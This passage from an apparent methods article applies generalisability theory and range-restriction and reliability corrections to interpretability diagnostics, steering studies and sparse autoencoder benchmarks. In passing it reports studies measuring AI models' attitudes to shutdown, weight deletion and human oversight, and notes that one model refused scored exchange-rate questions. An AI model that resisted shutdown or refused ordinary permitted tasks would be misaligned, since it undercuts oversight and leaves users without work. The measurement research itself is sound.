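Diagnostic A has the highest average and scores highest on three of the four concepts. The variance of the three averages is 1.0. Subtracting from each score the part that the diagnostic's average and the concept's average account for leaves residuals with a variance of 4.67. The choice of concepts would therefore give averages over four concepts a variance of 4.67/4, or 1.17, even if the diagnostics were equally good overall. The estimate of v_d is 1.0 − 1.17, or −0.17. A variance can't be negative, so researchers usually replace such an estimate with zero. On these data, A's lead is no larger than one would expect from the choice of concepts alone.

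### Fifty models or fifty concepts

Suppose a large study has found that v_d = 1, v_dc = 4, v_dm = 0.5 and v_res = 2. These figures are invented too, and they describe diagnostics whose merits depend much more on the concept than on the model. With five concepts and five models,

G = 1 / (1 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.08) = 0.51

The next table compares this with two ways of making the study ten times as large. It also gives the probability that, of two diagnostics picked at random, the one with the higher average in the study is also better over the whole target population. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this probability is ½ + arcsin(√G)/π.

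| Concepts | Models | G, concepts random | Chance of picking the better diagnostic | G, concepts fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.51 | 75% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.55 | 77% | 0.99 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.84 | 87% | 0.91 |

Testing the same five concepts on 45 more models hardly raises G. The term v_dc/n_c stays at 0.8 however many models there are, so G cannot exceed 0.56. Adding 45 concepts instead takes the same effort and raises G to 0.84.

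The last column shows how a researcher could reach the opposite conclusion. If the researcher treats the five concepts as fixed, the diagnostic-by-concept variance counts as a real difference between diagnostics, and adding models raises G from 0.91 to 0.99. The researcher would see the same diagnostic win in model after model and might reasonably consider the result very secure, but it would be secure only for those five concepts. This is Clark's problem, with 50 models in place of the 300 readers.

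All of this depends on v_dc being large. If the values of v_dc and v_dm were swapped, 50 models would be the better choice. A small study can't establish which is larger. Shavelson and Webb call estimating variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory, and they describe simulations by Smith in which stable estimates for a facet required at least eight conditions of it. Estimating the variance between the objects of measurement was even harder, requiring at least 800 observations in total. Five concepts are too few to show reliably how much the choice of concepts matters, and two or three rival diagnostics are too few for a good estimate of v_d.

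### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have recently applied the theory to the behaviour of AI models, with benchmarks or prompt formats in place of concepts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model ran on its own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps such as splitting a question among several model calls, and the study scored 60,112 responses in all.

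The generalisability analysis treated models as the object of measurement and benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. One model lacked usable results on sycophancy, which left five models. G was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average safety scores reflected differences that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The model-by-benchmark term made up 58.8% of the random variance, so which model looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51. Tripling the number of benchmarks alone would have roughly the same effect if benchmarks caused nearly all the error.

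However, the 95% interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879. Gringras obtained it by resampling the models, of which there were only five. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark gives a G of 0.58, using the data before exclusions gives 0.00, and a method that can include the sixth model gives 0.37. These data therefore can't show whether an overall safety score is worthless or quite good, and Gringras concludes that they don't support using one to decide whether to deploy a model. A comparison of five diagnostics would have the same problem.

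*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) reports a firmer result about attempts to measure what AI models prefer, for instance whether they would accept being shut down. Hung asked eight models about 15 such outcomes in five prompt formats, five times each. The formats included choosing between two outcomes, stating a rate of exchange between them, and giving up points to avoid one. Only five models gave complete enough data for the main analysis. Claude was left out because it often refused to answer and gave zero for every scored question about exchange rates.

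The object here is a model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes relative to other models. The part of the profile that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.0279. The part that changed with the format had a variance of 0.1963, or 87.6% of the two combined. Noise alone can produce some apparent disagreement, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the format made no difference. The share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%, well below the observed figure. With a residual of 0.3279, the coefficient is

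G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Asking every question ten times instead of five would raise this only to 0.378, while using ten formats instead of five would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

Even that projection assumes that new formats would differ from one another as much as the first five do. Averaged over all the models, two of Hung's formats, one asking for a choice and the other asking the model to predict its own choice, ordered the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Another similar pair correlated at 0.86, but correlations between formats from different families were as low as −0.29. Someone who had tested only the two choice formats would have overestimated how well formats agree. A concept sample made up entirely of capitals, currencies and languages could mislead in the same way, however many items it contained.

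Averaging over outcomes also hid large differences between them. G was 0.894 for a model's attitude to human oversight alone, but for four other outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights, Hung could detect no stable difference between models. A diagnostic could likewise be dependable for some concepts and useless for others, and a single coefficient would not show this.

Neither study gives reason to expect that concepts will be the main source of error for interpretability diagnostics in particular. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the main source changes with the task. In a set of safety ratings judged by other language models, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice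 knowledge test, the choice of questions accounted for about 80%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies everything likely to vary in use.

Messing also simulated ordinary confidence intervals that ignore such sources. As the number of test items grew, the intervals contained the true value less often, because they became narrower while the error from using one prompt and one judge stayed the same size. Intervals for a diagnostic would also contain the true value less often if a researcher kept adding models and ignored the choice of concepts.

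Unlike Gringras and Hung, Messing treats models as fixed, arguing that researchers usually choose them on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of models. This suits a safety team that needs a diagnostic for one particular model, but not a team that validates a diagnostic on small models for later use on a large one, where its scores may not even mean the same thing.

### What hand-picked concepts are a sample of

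If nobody drew the concepts at random, it isn't obvious what population v_dc describes. Jane Loevinger made this objection to test theory in 1965. Shavelson and Webb quote Loevinger's description of how test items are chosen, "almost invariably expert selection rather than random sampling". Loevinger's deeper objection was that a population must have members that someone could list, at least in principle. Nobody has a list of all the concepts a language model represents, or a rule for deciding whether deception is one concept or many.

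Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) object to Yarkoni's proposal on similar grounds in *There is no generalizability crisis*, one of 38 commentaries on his article. They argue that the set of all possible ways to test a psychological concept "is impossible to define", so a statistical model can't treat the tests in a study as draws from it. In *Replies to commentaries on the generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) accepts, or at least leaves open, that generalisability may not be the only productive way to frame the problem.

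Shavelson and Webb answer Loevinger with exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A set of items is exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probabilities anyone should assign to the results. On this view, a researcher who picked twenty capital cities by hand can treat the facet as random if there is no reason to expect twenty other capitals to behave differently.

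This works well for capitals, but the formula doesn't apply to concepts that aren't exchangeable with the ones sampled. Deception isn't exchangeable with capitals, so a study of capitals isn't informative about it, however large n_c is. If a researcher included concepts because steering was already known to work on them, those concepts aren't exchangeable even with others of their own kind. Shavelson and Webb suggest that on de Finetti's view "random facets abound". That seems too generous for concept samples, because the people who choose the concepts often have some idea of the results. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses the choice of test items alongside other decisions that researchers can exploit to make even impossible findings statistically significant. If the chosen concepts resemble one another more than those in the target population do, v_dc will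 come out too small and G too high.

Rejecting the random model doesn't justify the broader claim, though. If the concepts aren't a sample of anything, they are a fixed facet, and the conclusion covers only them. In the invented example, a researcher could then report a coefficient of 0.91, but only for those five concepts. Anyone who draws conclusions about other concepts is already treating the tested ones as representative, and using the formula only requires stating how representative they are assumed to be.

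Researchers can also meet Loevinger's deeper objection by listing concepts first and then sampling from the list at random. Wu and colleagues nearly did this with their 500 concepts, and their results apply to the list they drew from, whatever its biases. A safety team could list ways a model might mislead its users and sample from that list. Others would dispute what belonged on it, but they could see what the team meant by deception.

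Some psychologists think sampling is the wrong approach. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), another commentary on Yarkoni, argues that researchers can generalise only through a theory of what the cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings doesn't provide one. Simonsohn takes a similar view in *Stimulus Plots* (2025), which recommends choosing stimuli that test whether an effect happens for the supposed reason. Simonsohn thinks five to ten stimuli can be more than enough, and recommends plotting the result for each one because an average can hide differences between them.

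One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of whether people prefer partners who adopt an expansive pose. For Black partners, the pose made almost no difference on average. Participants chose them 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But participants chose one of these partners 47% of the time in a closed pose and only 13% in an open one, and the typical effect for an individual partner, ignoring its direction, was 12.7 percentage points. In generalisability theory terms, there was almost no main effect and a large interaction with the stimuli. The variance component would have shown that the effect differed between partners, but a researcher would have to look at the individual photographs to find out why.

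Simonsohn's advice suits steering diagnostics well because there is already a theory to test. If A_lin works by detecting whether a layer pushes towards a particular output word, it should fail for concepts that have no such word. Testing ten concepts chosen to separate those cases would tell a researcher more about how A_lin handles deception than testing another fifty word pairs. It wouldn't show how often A_lin fails or how large its typical error is. Both depend on how common each kind of concept is among those a user cares about, so a researcher who needs these figures still has to sample from those concepts.

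## How the spread of the chosen concepts changes a correlation

Choosing concepts that differ too much or too little can produce a misleading correlation, even if they are the right kinds of concept. The correlation depends on the size of a diagnostic's errors relative to the differences between the concepts, so it rises if the concepts become more varied and the errors stay the same size. Test developers usually have too little variation. For example, a university that admits only high scorers will find a weak correlation between its entrance test and later grades, because the low scorers never enrol and so never get grades. Statisticians have had a formula since 1903 that can correct for either too little or too much variation, but the 24-concept data violate its assumptions quite badly.

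### The same errors with a different correlation

Suppose the steering effect y depends on the diagnostic x through a straight line, y = a + bx + e, where the errors e have standard deviation σ. If s is the standard deviation of x among the tested concepts, the correlation is

r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

Increasing s raises r even if b and σ stay the same. Thorndike's formula for direct selection, published in 1949 and derived from Karl Pearson's work, follows from this:

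r_c = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the sample, r_c is the estimated correlation in the target population, and u is the diagnostic's standard deviation in the target population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. "Direct" means that the researcher selected cases by their score on x itself.

Take a diagnostic that correlates at 0.80 with steering over a sample twice as spread out as the target population. Then u is 0.5, and

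r_c = 0.40 / √(1 − 0.64 + 0.16) = 0.55

The diagnostic's typical error is the same size in the sample and the target population. In the sample, it is 60% of the typical error from guessing the average effect. In the target population, it is 83%, because the effects there are closer together and guessing the average works better. Someone who chose the diagnostic for its correlation of 0.80 in the sample would probably find it less useful than they expected.

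Personnel psychologists mostly apply the formula in the other direction. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives the example of a job test that correlates at 0.30 with performance among the people a company hired. If the scores of all applicants were twice as spread out as those of the people hired, the estimated correlation for all applicants would be 0.53.

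The slope b doesn't depend on the spread. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) illustrates this with 5,000 simulated cases and a correlation of 0.60. Selecting cases by their score on x changes the correlation but not the line for predicting y. By the formula, removing every case below the average on x would lower the correlation to about 0.41. So the slope and the typical error are more useful than the correlation to someone whose concepts differ from the tested ones, and a validation study could easily report all three.

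The spread can also differ between models when the concepts stay the same. Billa measured the steering correlation over 23 concepts in five Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation rose from 0.42 in the smallest model to 0.86 in the largest, and Billa takes this as a sign that the diagnostic becomes more informative in larger models. But the number of concepts with an A_lin above 0.1 also rose, from five to nine, and the mean A_lin roughly doubled. In the smallest model, most concepts had an A_lin near the minimum, so there was less variation for the diagnostic to predict. Greater spread may therefore explain some of the rise in correlation. Separating its effect from that of a more informative diagnostic would require the standard deviation of A_lin and the size of the prediction errors in each model.

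### Obvious successes and obvious failures

A researcher with time to test only twenty concepts might pick ten that should steer well and ten that shouldn't. Psychologists call this an extreme-groups design. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, explain that researchers often use it to gain statistical power but tend to overlook its costs, which include an inflated correlation.

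The next table lists the formula's results for concepts whose diagnostic scores follow a normal distribution. It compares the correlation over all concepts with the correlation over only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

| All concepts | Top and bottom quarters | Top and bottom tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Choosing only extreme cases increases moderate correlations the most, as also noted by Preacher (2015), who advises against generalising these correlations to the population or including them in meta-analyses. The design is still good for testing whether a relationship exists, since a real one is easier to detect among extreme cases. It also leaves the regression slope unbiased.

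That last advantage disappears if the researcher chooses concepts by how well they steer. This is probably more common in interpretability, because researchers are more likely to know from earlier papers which concepts steer well than to know their diagnostic scores. Suppose both measurements have a standard deviation of 1 in the target population and correlate at 0.5, so that one extra unit on the diagnostic goes with half a unit of extra steering. If the researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters by steering effect, the correlation again rises to 0.62, but the slope also rises, from 0.50 to 0.76. Predictions based on that slope would overstate the real differences in steering by about half.

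### Selection on something else

Researchers often choose concepts without using either measurement. The choice may instead depend on how familiar a concept is, how easily it fits into a template, or a hunch about what will work. Psychometricians call this indirect selection, and Le and Schmidt (2006) say that range restriction is almost always indirect.

How much it matters depends on how closely the reason for selection is related to the diagnostic. Call the reason z, and suppose the sample is v times as spread out on z as the target population. If z and the diagnostic correlate at ρ in the target population, a formula in *Indirect Selection* implies that the sample is

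√(1 + ρ²(v² − 1))

times as spread out on the diagnostic. With v = 2 and a ρ of 0.3, this is only 1.13. With a ρ of 0.7 it is 1.57. A researcher who favours familiar concepts will therefore do little harm if familiarity has little to do with the diagnostic.

Thorndike had a separate formula for this case, which needs all three correlations in the sample:

r_c = (r + r_xz r_yz(U² − 1)) / √((1 + r_xz²(U² − 1))(1 + r_yz²(U² − 1)))

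U is the target population's spread on z divided by the sample's. Suppose the diagnostic and the steering effect correlate at 0.80 in the sample, each correlates with z at 0.70, and the sample is twice as spread out on z as the target population, so U is 0.5. The estimated correlation in the target population is then 0.68. A researcher who used the direct formula to correct only for the excess spread in the diagnostic's scores would get 0.73. This is too high because selection on z also affects the steering effect by routes other than the diagnostic.

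The formula is little help when nobody recorded z, and researchers rarely record their hunches as numbers. Psychometricians use a correction called Case IV when the selection variable is unrecorded. According to *Revisiting Case IV*, the correction assumes that this variable has a partial correlation of zero with performance, which nobody can test and which may be difficult to meet. For steering, this would mean that the researcher's hunch adds no information about the steering effect beyond what the diagnostic captures. The assumption fails if the researcher picked concepts because earlier papers had steered them successfully.

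### The formula on the 24 concepts

Thorndike's direct formula assumes, as *Direct Selection* also states, that the relationship is linear and that the points scatter equally around the line at every value of the diagnostic. The user also has to know the diagnostic's spread in the target population. We can test the formula on Billa's 24 concepts on Gemma-2-2B by treating the twelve with an A_lin above 0.1 as the sample and all 24 as the target population, then comparing the formula's estimate with the actual correlation. In this test, the selection is direct and the spread is known exactly.

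Above the cut-off, Pearson's correlation is 0.58 and the standard deviation of A_lin is 0.149. Over all 24 concepts the standard deviation is 0.166, so u is 1.12, and

r_c = (0.58 × 1.12) / √(1 − 0.58² + 0.58² × 1.12²) = 0.62

The actual correlation over all 24 is 0.78. The table also shows the correlation predicted for each half from the full set.

| Starting from | Predicting | u | Formula | Actual |
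|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 concepts above 0.1 | All 24 | 1.12 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| All 24 | 12 above 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| All 24 | 12 below 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Unequal scatter explains most of the gap between 0.62 and 0.78. The formula assumes that the low concepts scatter as widely around the line as the high ones, but the low ones cluster tightly at the floor and the high ones scatter about ten times as widely. Using the high concepts' slope with the actual scatter of the full set gives a correlation of about 0.75. The linearity assumption matters less, since the slope is similar above the cut-off (0.26) and over the full set (0.29).

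With only twelve concepts, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.58 runs from 0.00 to 0.86. Judging from the correlations alone, the formula's error could be due to chance, but a tenfold difference in scatter is much too large to be explained that way.

The second row of the table probably matters most to a user. Someone who knew only the full-set correlation of 0.78 and wanted to compare concepts that steer at least somewhat would expect a correlation of 0.74 after the correction, but the actual figure is 0.58. In the third row, the formula predicts almost no correlation among the low concepts, yet the correlation is as high as in the full set, even though their steering effects are all tiny.

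Narrowing the range does not always lower the correlation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Billa reports a rank correlation of 0.86 over 23 concepts and 0.93 over the ten above the cut-off. Ten concepts are too few to draw much from the rise, but it is another reason not to assume that a standard correction will fit.

When a diagnostic takes as little compute as A_lin, a better option is for a team to compute it for every concept on its own list before steering any of them. This gives the target spread directly and shows whether the concepts cluster at the floor. The team can then steer a few concepts from each part of the range and measure the scatter there, so it doesn't have to assume equal scatter as the formula does.

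### The dispute over job tests

Correcting for range restriction can overstate a correlation, as a revision in personnel psychology illustrates. For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance was 0.51, after corrections for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the range corrections had been too large, and lowered the estimate to 0.31. Structured interviews, at 0.42, replaced ability tests as the best single predictor.

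Their argument concerned studies that tested people already in the job. The company may have hired them years earlier using interviews or references, so the selection on the test is indirect. Suppose that hiring halved the spread of whatever the company selected on, and that this correlated with the test at 0.3. The formula for indirect selection then implies that the employees' test scores keep 97% of the applicants' spread, so almost no correction is needed. Earlier meta-analyses had applied much larger corrections to these studies, using estimates of how much hiring narrows the spread from studies that tested applicants before hiring.

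Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that restriction among existing employees can be substantial under realistic conditions, and that failing to correct for it would then understate how well the tests work. The two sides can disagree because the amount of restriction depends on how strongly the company's hiring method correlates with the test. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.7 would leave the employees with only 80% of the spread. Sackett and colleagues answered that it is better not to correct without a credible estimate of the restriction in the studies at hand.

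In interpretability too, it seems right to leave the correlation uncorrected when a researcher can't estimate the target spread. A personnel psychologist who doesn't correct will usually report too low a correlation, but with a deliberately varied set of concepts, the uncorrected correlation is more likely to be too high. The researcher should therefore say that it applies to a set of concepts as varied as the tested ones.

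### Correcting for noise

Measurement error lowers a correlation whatever the spread, and here too there is a textbook remedy, due to Charles Spearman in 1904. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of both reliabilities multiplied together estimates what it would be without noise:

r* = r / √(r_xx r_yy)

For a diagnostic, it usually makes sense to correct the correlation only for noise in the criterion, because users want to predict the real steering effect but have to use the noisy diagnostic to do it. Brown and colleagues describe the same practice for job tests, whose noise also affects real hiring decisions.

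Reliability also depends on spread, so the two corrections interact. Suppose that for the earlier diagnostic, with a correlation of 0.80 in a sample twice as spread out as the target population, the steering measurements have a reliability of 0.90 in the sample. In the target population their reliability is 0.81, because the same noise is larger relative to the smaller differences between concepts. Correcting for spread first gives 0.55, and dividing by √0.81 gives 0.62. Brown and colleagues show that correcting for noise first, with the sample's reliability, gives the same answer. Mixing the two procedures gives a different one. They also point out that a corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error.

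When the reliabilities are low, Spearman's formula can give impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two measures of how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn: the size of the network's error early in training, and how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuated. They trained the network with two random seeds and correlated the two measures separately within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. The corrected correlation was impossible in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

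This happens because the formula divides by an estimate that can fall close to zero. If both reliabilities are 0.2, the formula should multiply the correlation by five, but if both are estimated at 0.02, it will multiply by fifty. Li and Ni prove that, over the cases where both estimates are positive, the average squared error of the textbook correction is infinite, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds.

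Their alternative is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval, which makes the correction smaller. Otherwise the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says so. In simulations with a reliability of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, this rule left the correlation uncorrected in 94% of runs with 20 cases, 87% with 50 and 12% with 500. With 500 cases, it more than halved the average squared error. Most concept samples are closer to 20 than to 500, so a researcher with noisy steering measurements should expect to leave the correlation uncorrected. The textbook formula worked well with a reliability of 0.8, though less correction is needed at that level.

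All of this assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent. When Li and Ni took both difficulty measures from the same training run, the errors correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate. Steering studies could have the same problem. Billa uses the same families of prompts to compute A_lin and to build the steering vectors, so an unusually clear set of prompts could raise both measurements. Shared noise like this inflates the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliabilities would inflate it further. Using a different half of the prompts for each measurement would avoid this.

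### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, studied measurements of whole SAEs instead of single concepts, but the effect of spread is the same. Researchers can't observe the "true" features of a language model, so they judge an SAE by indirect metrics, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. Chanin tested six kinds:

- Sparse probing trains a probe that may use only a few SAE features, and measures its accuracy.
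- The sae-probes version does the same on 113 datasets instead of five.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender. It deletes the SAE features linked to the unwanted attribute and measures how much the confusion decreases.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features that matter most for detecting one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work.
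- Automated interpretation measures how well a language model can describe what activates each feature.
- RAVEL tests whether changing SAE features can alter one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and leave its other attributes alone.

Several of these have settings, such as the number of features to delete, so the six kinds produce dozens of scores.

Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean score for sae-probes with five features, 23% for TPP with 50 deleted features, and 39% for TPP with ten. From these figures, Chanin calculated that the single-run scores of two SAEs must differ by at least 0.008 on sae-probes, or 0.086 on SCR with 500 deleted features, for the difference to be convincing.

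A metric can give consistent scores for one SAE and still fail to distinguish between two others. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, each from three random seeds, and scored them at intervals during training. This makes it possible to divide the variance in the scores by source, as in a generalisability study.

| Metric | Between variants | Between training seeds | Between checkpoints |
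|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| SCR, ten features deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Only seven of 34 scores had a between-variant share above 20%, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, which is how far the SAE's output differs from the original activations. Some of the variance between checkpoints is real improvement during training, so these shares are slightly too low. For nine scores, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Chanin calculates that random rankings would produce three different winners 38% of the time, so this result is less serious than it sounds.

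Chanin also trained four SAEs that differed much more, with two designs and two levels of sparsity. The metrics' rankings of these SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants. Someone who validated one metric against the others would conclude from the more varied SAEs that the metrics measure roughly the same thing, and from the similar variants that they have almost nothing in common.

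Range restriction could account for the whole drop in correlation from 0.44 to 0.08. Thorndike's formula gives a drop of that size if the spread shrinks to about a sixth, which is quite plausible here. The spread of sae-probes scores was five to seven times their jitter between checkpoints on the dissimilar SAEs, but smaller than the jitter on the similar ones, where jitter was measured slightly differently.

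But the two sets differed in other ways. The first average covers 30 metrics and the second 17, because Chanin left out those that were mostly noise on each set. The dissimilar SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens and the similar ones on 300 million, so the similar ones may have been further from convergence. Each ranking also contains only four SAEs, so swapping two neighbours changes its correlation with another ranking by at least 0.2. The metrics may also agree on the dissimilar SAEs because they all respond to sparsity, whether or not sparsity makes an SAE better. The drop is therefore consistent with range restriction, but the experiment can't show that range restriction caused it. A fairer test would train a series of SAEs with gradually smaller differences and apply the same metrics to all of them.

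### Adding extreme cases to a known truth

Chanin's other experiment comes closer to a controlled test of spread. It replaces the language model with synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so researchers can measure how well an SAE recovers them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, each with room for 4,096 features, and correlated the metrics with the accuracy of the recovered directions. The experiment excluded automated interpretation and RAVEL because they need real language.

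Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations of up to 0.87 depending on the task and the number of features. The correlation for SCR was 0.65 with ten deleted features and −0.64 with 500. For TPP, it was −0.03 with ten. On the easiest probing task, almost every SAE scored above 99%, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This ceiling effect probably helps explain why the correlation there was only 0.49 with 16 features, compared with 0.76 with four.

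Chanin then added four extreme cases. Three were SAEs deliberately damaged with random or shuffled weights, and the fourth was a perfect SAE built from the true features. Chanin also repeated the exercise on altered versions of the synthetic data, with five trained SAEs instead of 35.

| Metric and data | Trained SAEs only | With four extreme cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, main data | 0.49 | 0.58 |
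| Sparse probing, features half as frequent | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| SCR, main data | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| SCR, features 1.5 times as frequent | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| TPP on features the SAE has no room for, more variable strengths | 0.90 | −0.03 |

The second row shows the most misleading form of range enhancement. Among SAEs that someone might use, the metric's ranking was unrelated to the ground truth, although Chanin attributes this mainly to a relationship that rises and then falls. Adding four cases that are easy to identify without a metric made the correlation look respectable. Including a few concepts that obviously can't steer a model could similarly inflate the correlation for a steering diagnostic.

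However, adding extreme cases raises a correlation only if the metric scores them in line with the rest. SCR gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, so adding it didn't raise the correlation. In the last row, the perfect SAE contains none of the features being tested and presumably scores badly, which would help to explain the drop from 0.90. All of these correlations are rough, because the altered versions include only five trained SAEs. Still, a metric that gives a perfect SAE a mediocre score has a fault that would be hard to see among ordinary cases, so extreme cases are useful for finding such faults as long as they are left out of the headline correlation.

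### Ninety SAEs and a changed criterion

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more understandable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured a feature's interpretability by having a language model write a description of it and use that description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. They measured steering with Wu and colleagues' 0-to-2 score. Each SAE's two scores were averages over 100 of its features.

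Kendall's τ measures agreement between the interpretability and steering scores as the share of SAE pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable SAE was better for steering in about 65% of pairs. For normally distributed data, this τ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45.

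Even this modest figure depends on the mix of SAEs. The number of features active at once ranged from about 50 to 820, which is probably a wider range than most users would consider. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average τ was 0.17. Range restriction could explain the lower average, but the results at individual sparsity levels don't fit a single relationship measured over a narrower range. τ was 0.54 at the sparsest level and −0.22 at the second-least sparse. With 15 SAEs at each level, chance alone could produce values between about −0.37 and 0.37, so the negative result may be noise. The positive result suggests that interpretability is a better guide for very sparse SAEs.

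To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues next amplified each feature, measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed, and kept the features with large changes. They tried several cut-offs and used whichever group steered best for each SAE. The average steering score more than doubled on all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. The correlation (τ) between interpretability and the improvement in steering was −0.069, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and utility vanishes among the most effective features.

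The spread of the predictor is the same in both analyses, because they cover the same 90 SAEs with the same interpretability scores. The selection resembles range restriction in that the remaining features all have large effects on the output. But u is exactly 1, so Thorndike's formula for direct selection predicts no drop in the correlation.

The criterion changed from the steering score in the first analysis to the percentage by which selection improved that score in the second. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.20 to 0.30 and another from 0.10 to 0.30. They now steer equally well, but the first has gained 50% and the second 200%. If more interpretable SAEs tend to start with higher scores, as the first analysis found, they have less room for a large percentage gain. They could therefore still steer better after selection even if τ is near zero.

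Noise may also have contributed. Some of the candidate groups contained only one to five features from each end of the ranking, whereas the original scores were averages over 100. Choosing the best of several small groups also favors those that scored well by chance.

The drop from 0.30 to −0.07 is therefore weak evidence about whether interpretability matters among features that steer well. A direct test would measure the interpretability of the selected features themselves and compare it with their final steering scores on new prompts. Both scores might vary less among the selected features, so the researchers would need to check for range restriction by reporting the spread before and after selection.

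## Studies that test many concepts or hold some back

Billa measured the 24-concept correlation on the same concepts in which the pattern first appeared, and correcting for noise or spread cannot fix this problem. Researchers can instead test many more concepts, or keep some out of the fitting and predict them afterwards. Several teams did one or both in 2025 and 2026, using concepts from sources that included researchers' own lists, questions written by a language model, and random draws from an SAE's dictionary. Most of the associations they report are weaker than Billa's, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the choice of concepts may not be the reason.

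### Thirty concepts kept out of the fitting

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, ran by far the largest of these tests. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, on 50 prompts from a public collection of instructions. For steering vectors, they used the difference in means at 45 strengths and the weights of a linear probe at 18. This produced about 1.4 million texts. A language model then labelled each text as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the text no longer answered the prompt sensibly, or a success if it answered the prompt and contained the concept. On a sample of 600 texts, these labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

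Fifty of the concepts are low-level formats and surface features, such as emojis, uppercase or opening with "Of course". Fifty mid-level ones are habits of discourse, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question. The fifty high-level ones are personas, topics and overall framings, such as writing like a lawyer or mentioning physics. Averaged over all strengths, difference-in-means steering succeeded on 9% to 12% of texts for low-level concepts, depending on the model, and on 20% to 30% at the other two levels. The lower rate for low-level concepts is surprising if steering works by pushing towards particular words, because several of these concepts are exact phrases. Others are very strict, though, such as writing exactly three bullet points, which a constant push is unlikely to produce.

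Fan and colleagues then trained SteerBoost to predict a text's class from its first few tokens. The model generates six tokens with steering on, then processes the same six tokens with steering off, so any difference in the activations must come from the steering. SteerBoost's inputs describe this difference at several layers and tokens, for instance how closely it points along the steering vector. They also include the vector's length and the steering strength. SteerBoost predicts the class using a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This takes much less computing than generating and grading the whole text, but unlike A_lin, it isn't available until steering has begun.

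Before training, Fan and colleagues set aside 30 concepts at random, ten from each level. They also set aside some prompts for the other 120 concepts, so they could test SteerBoost on training concepts with new prompts and, separately, on new concepts.

They scored it by macro-F1. For each class, precision P is the share of texts given that label that deserve it, and recall R is the share of texts deserving the label that get it. The F1 score combines the two:

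F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

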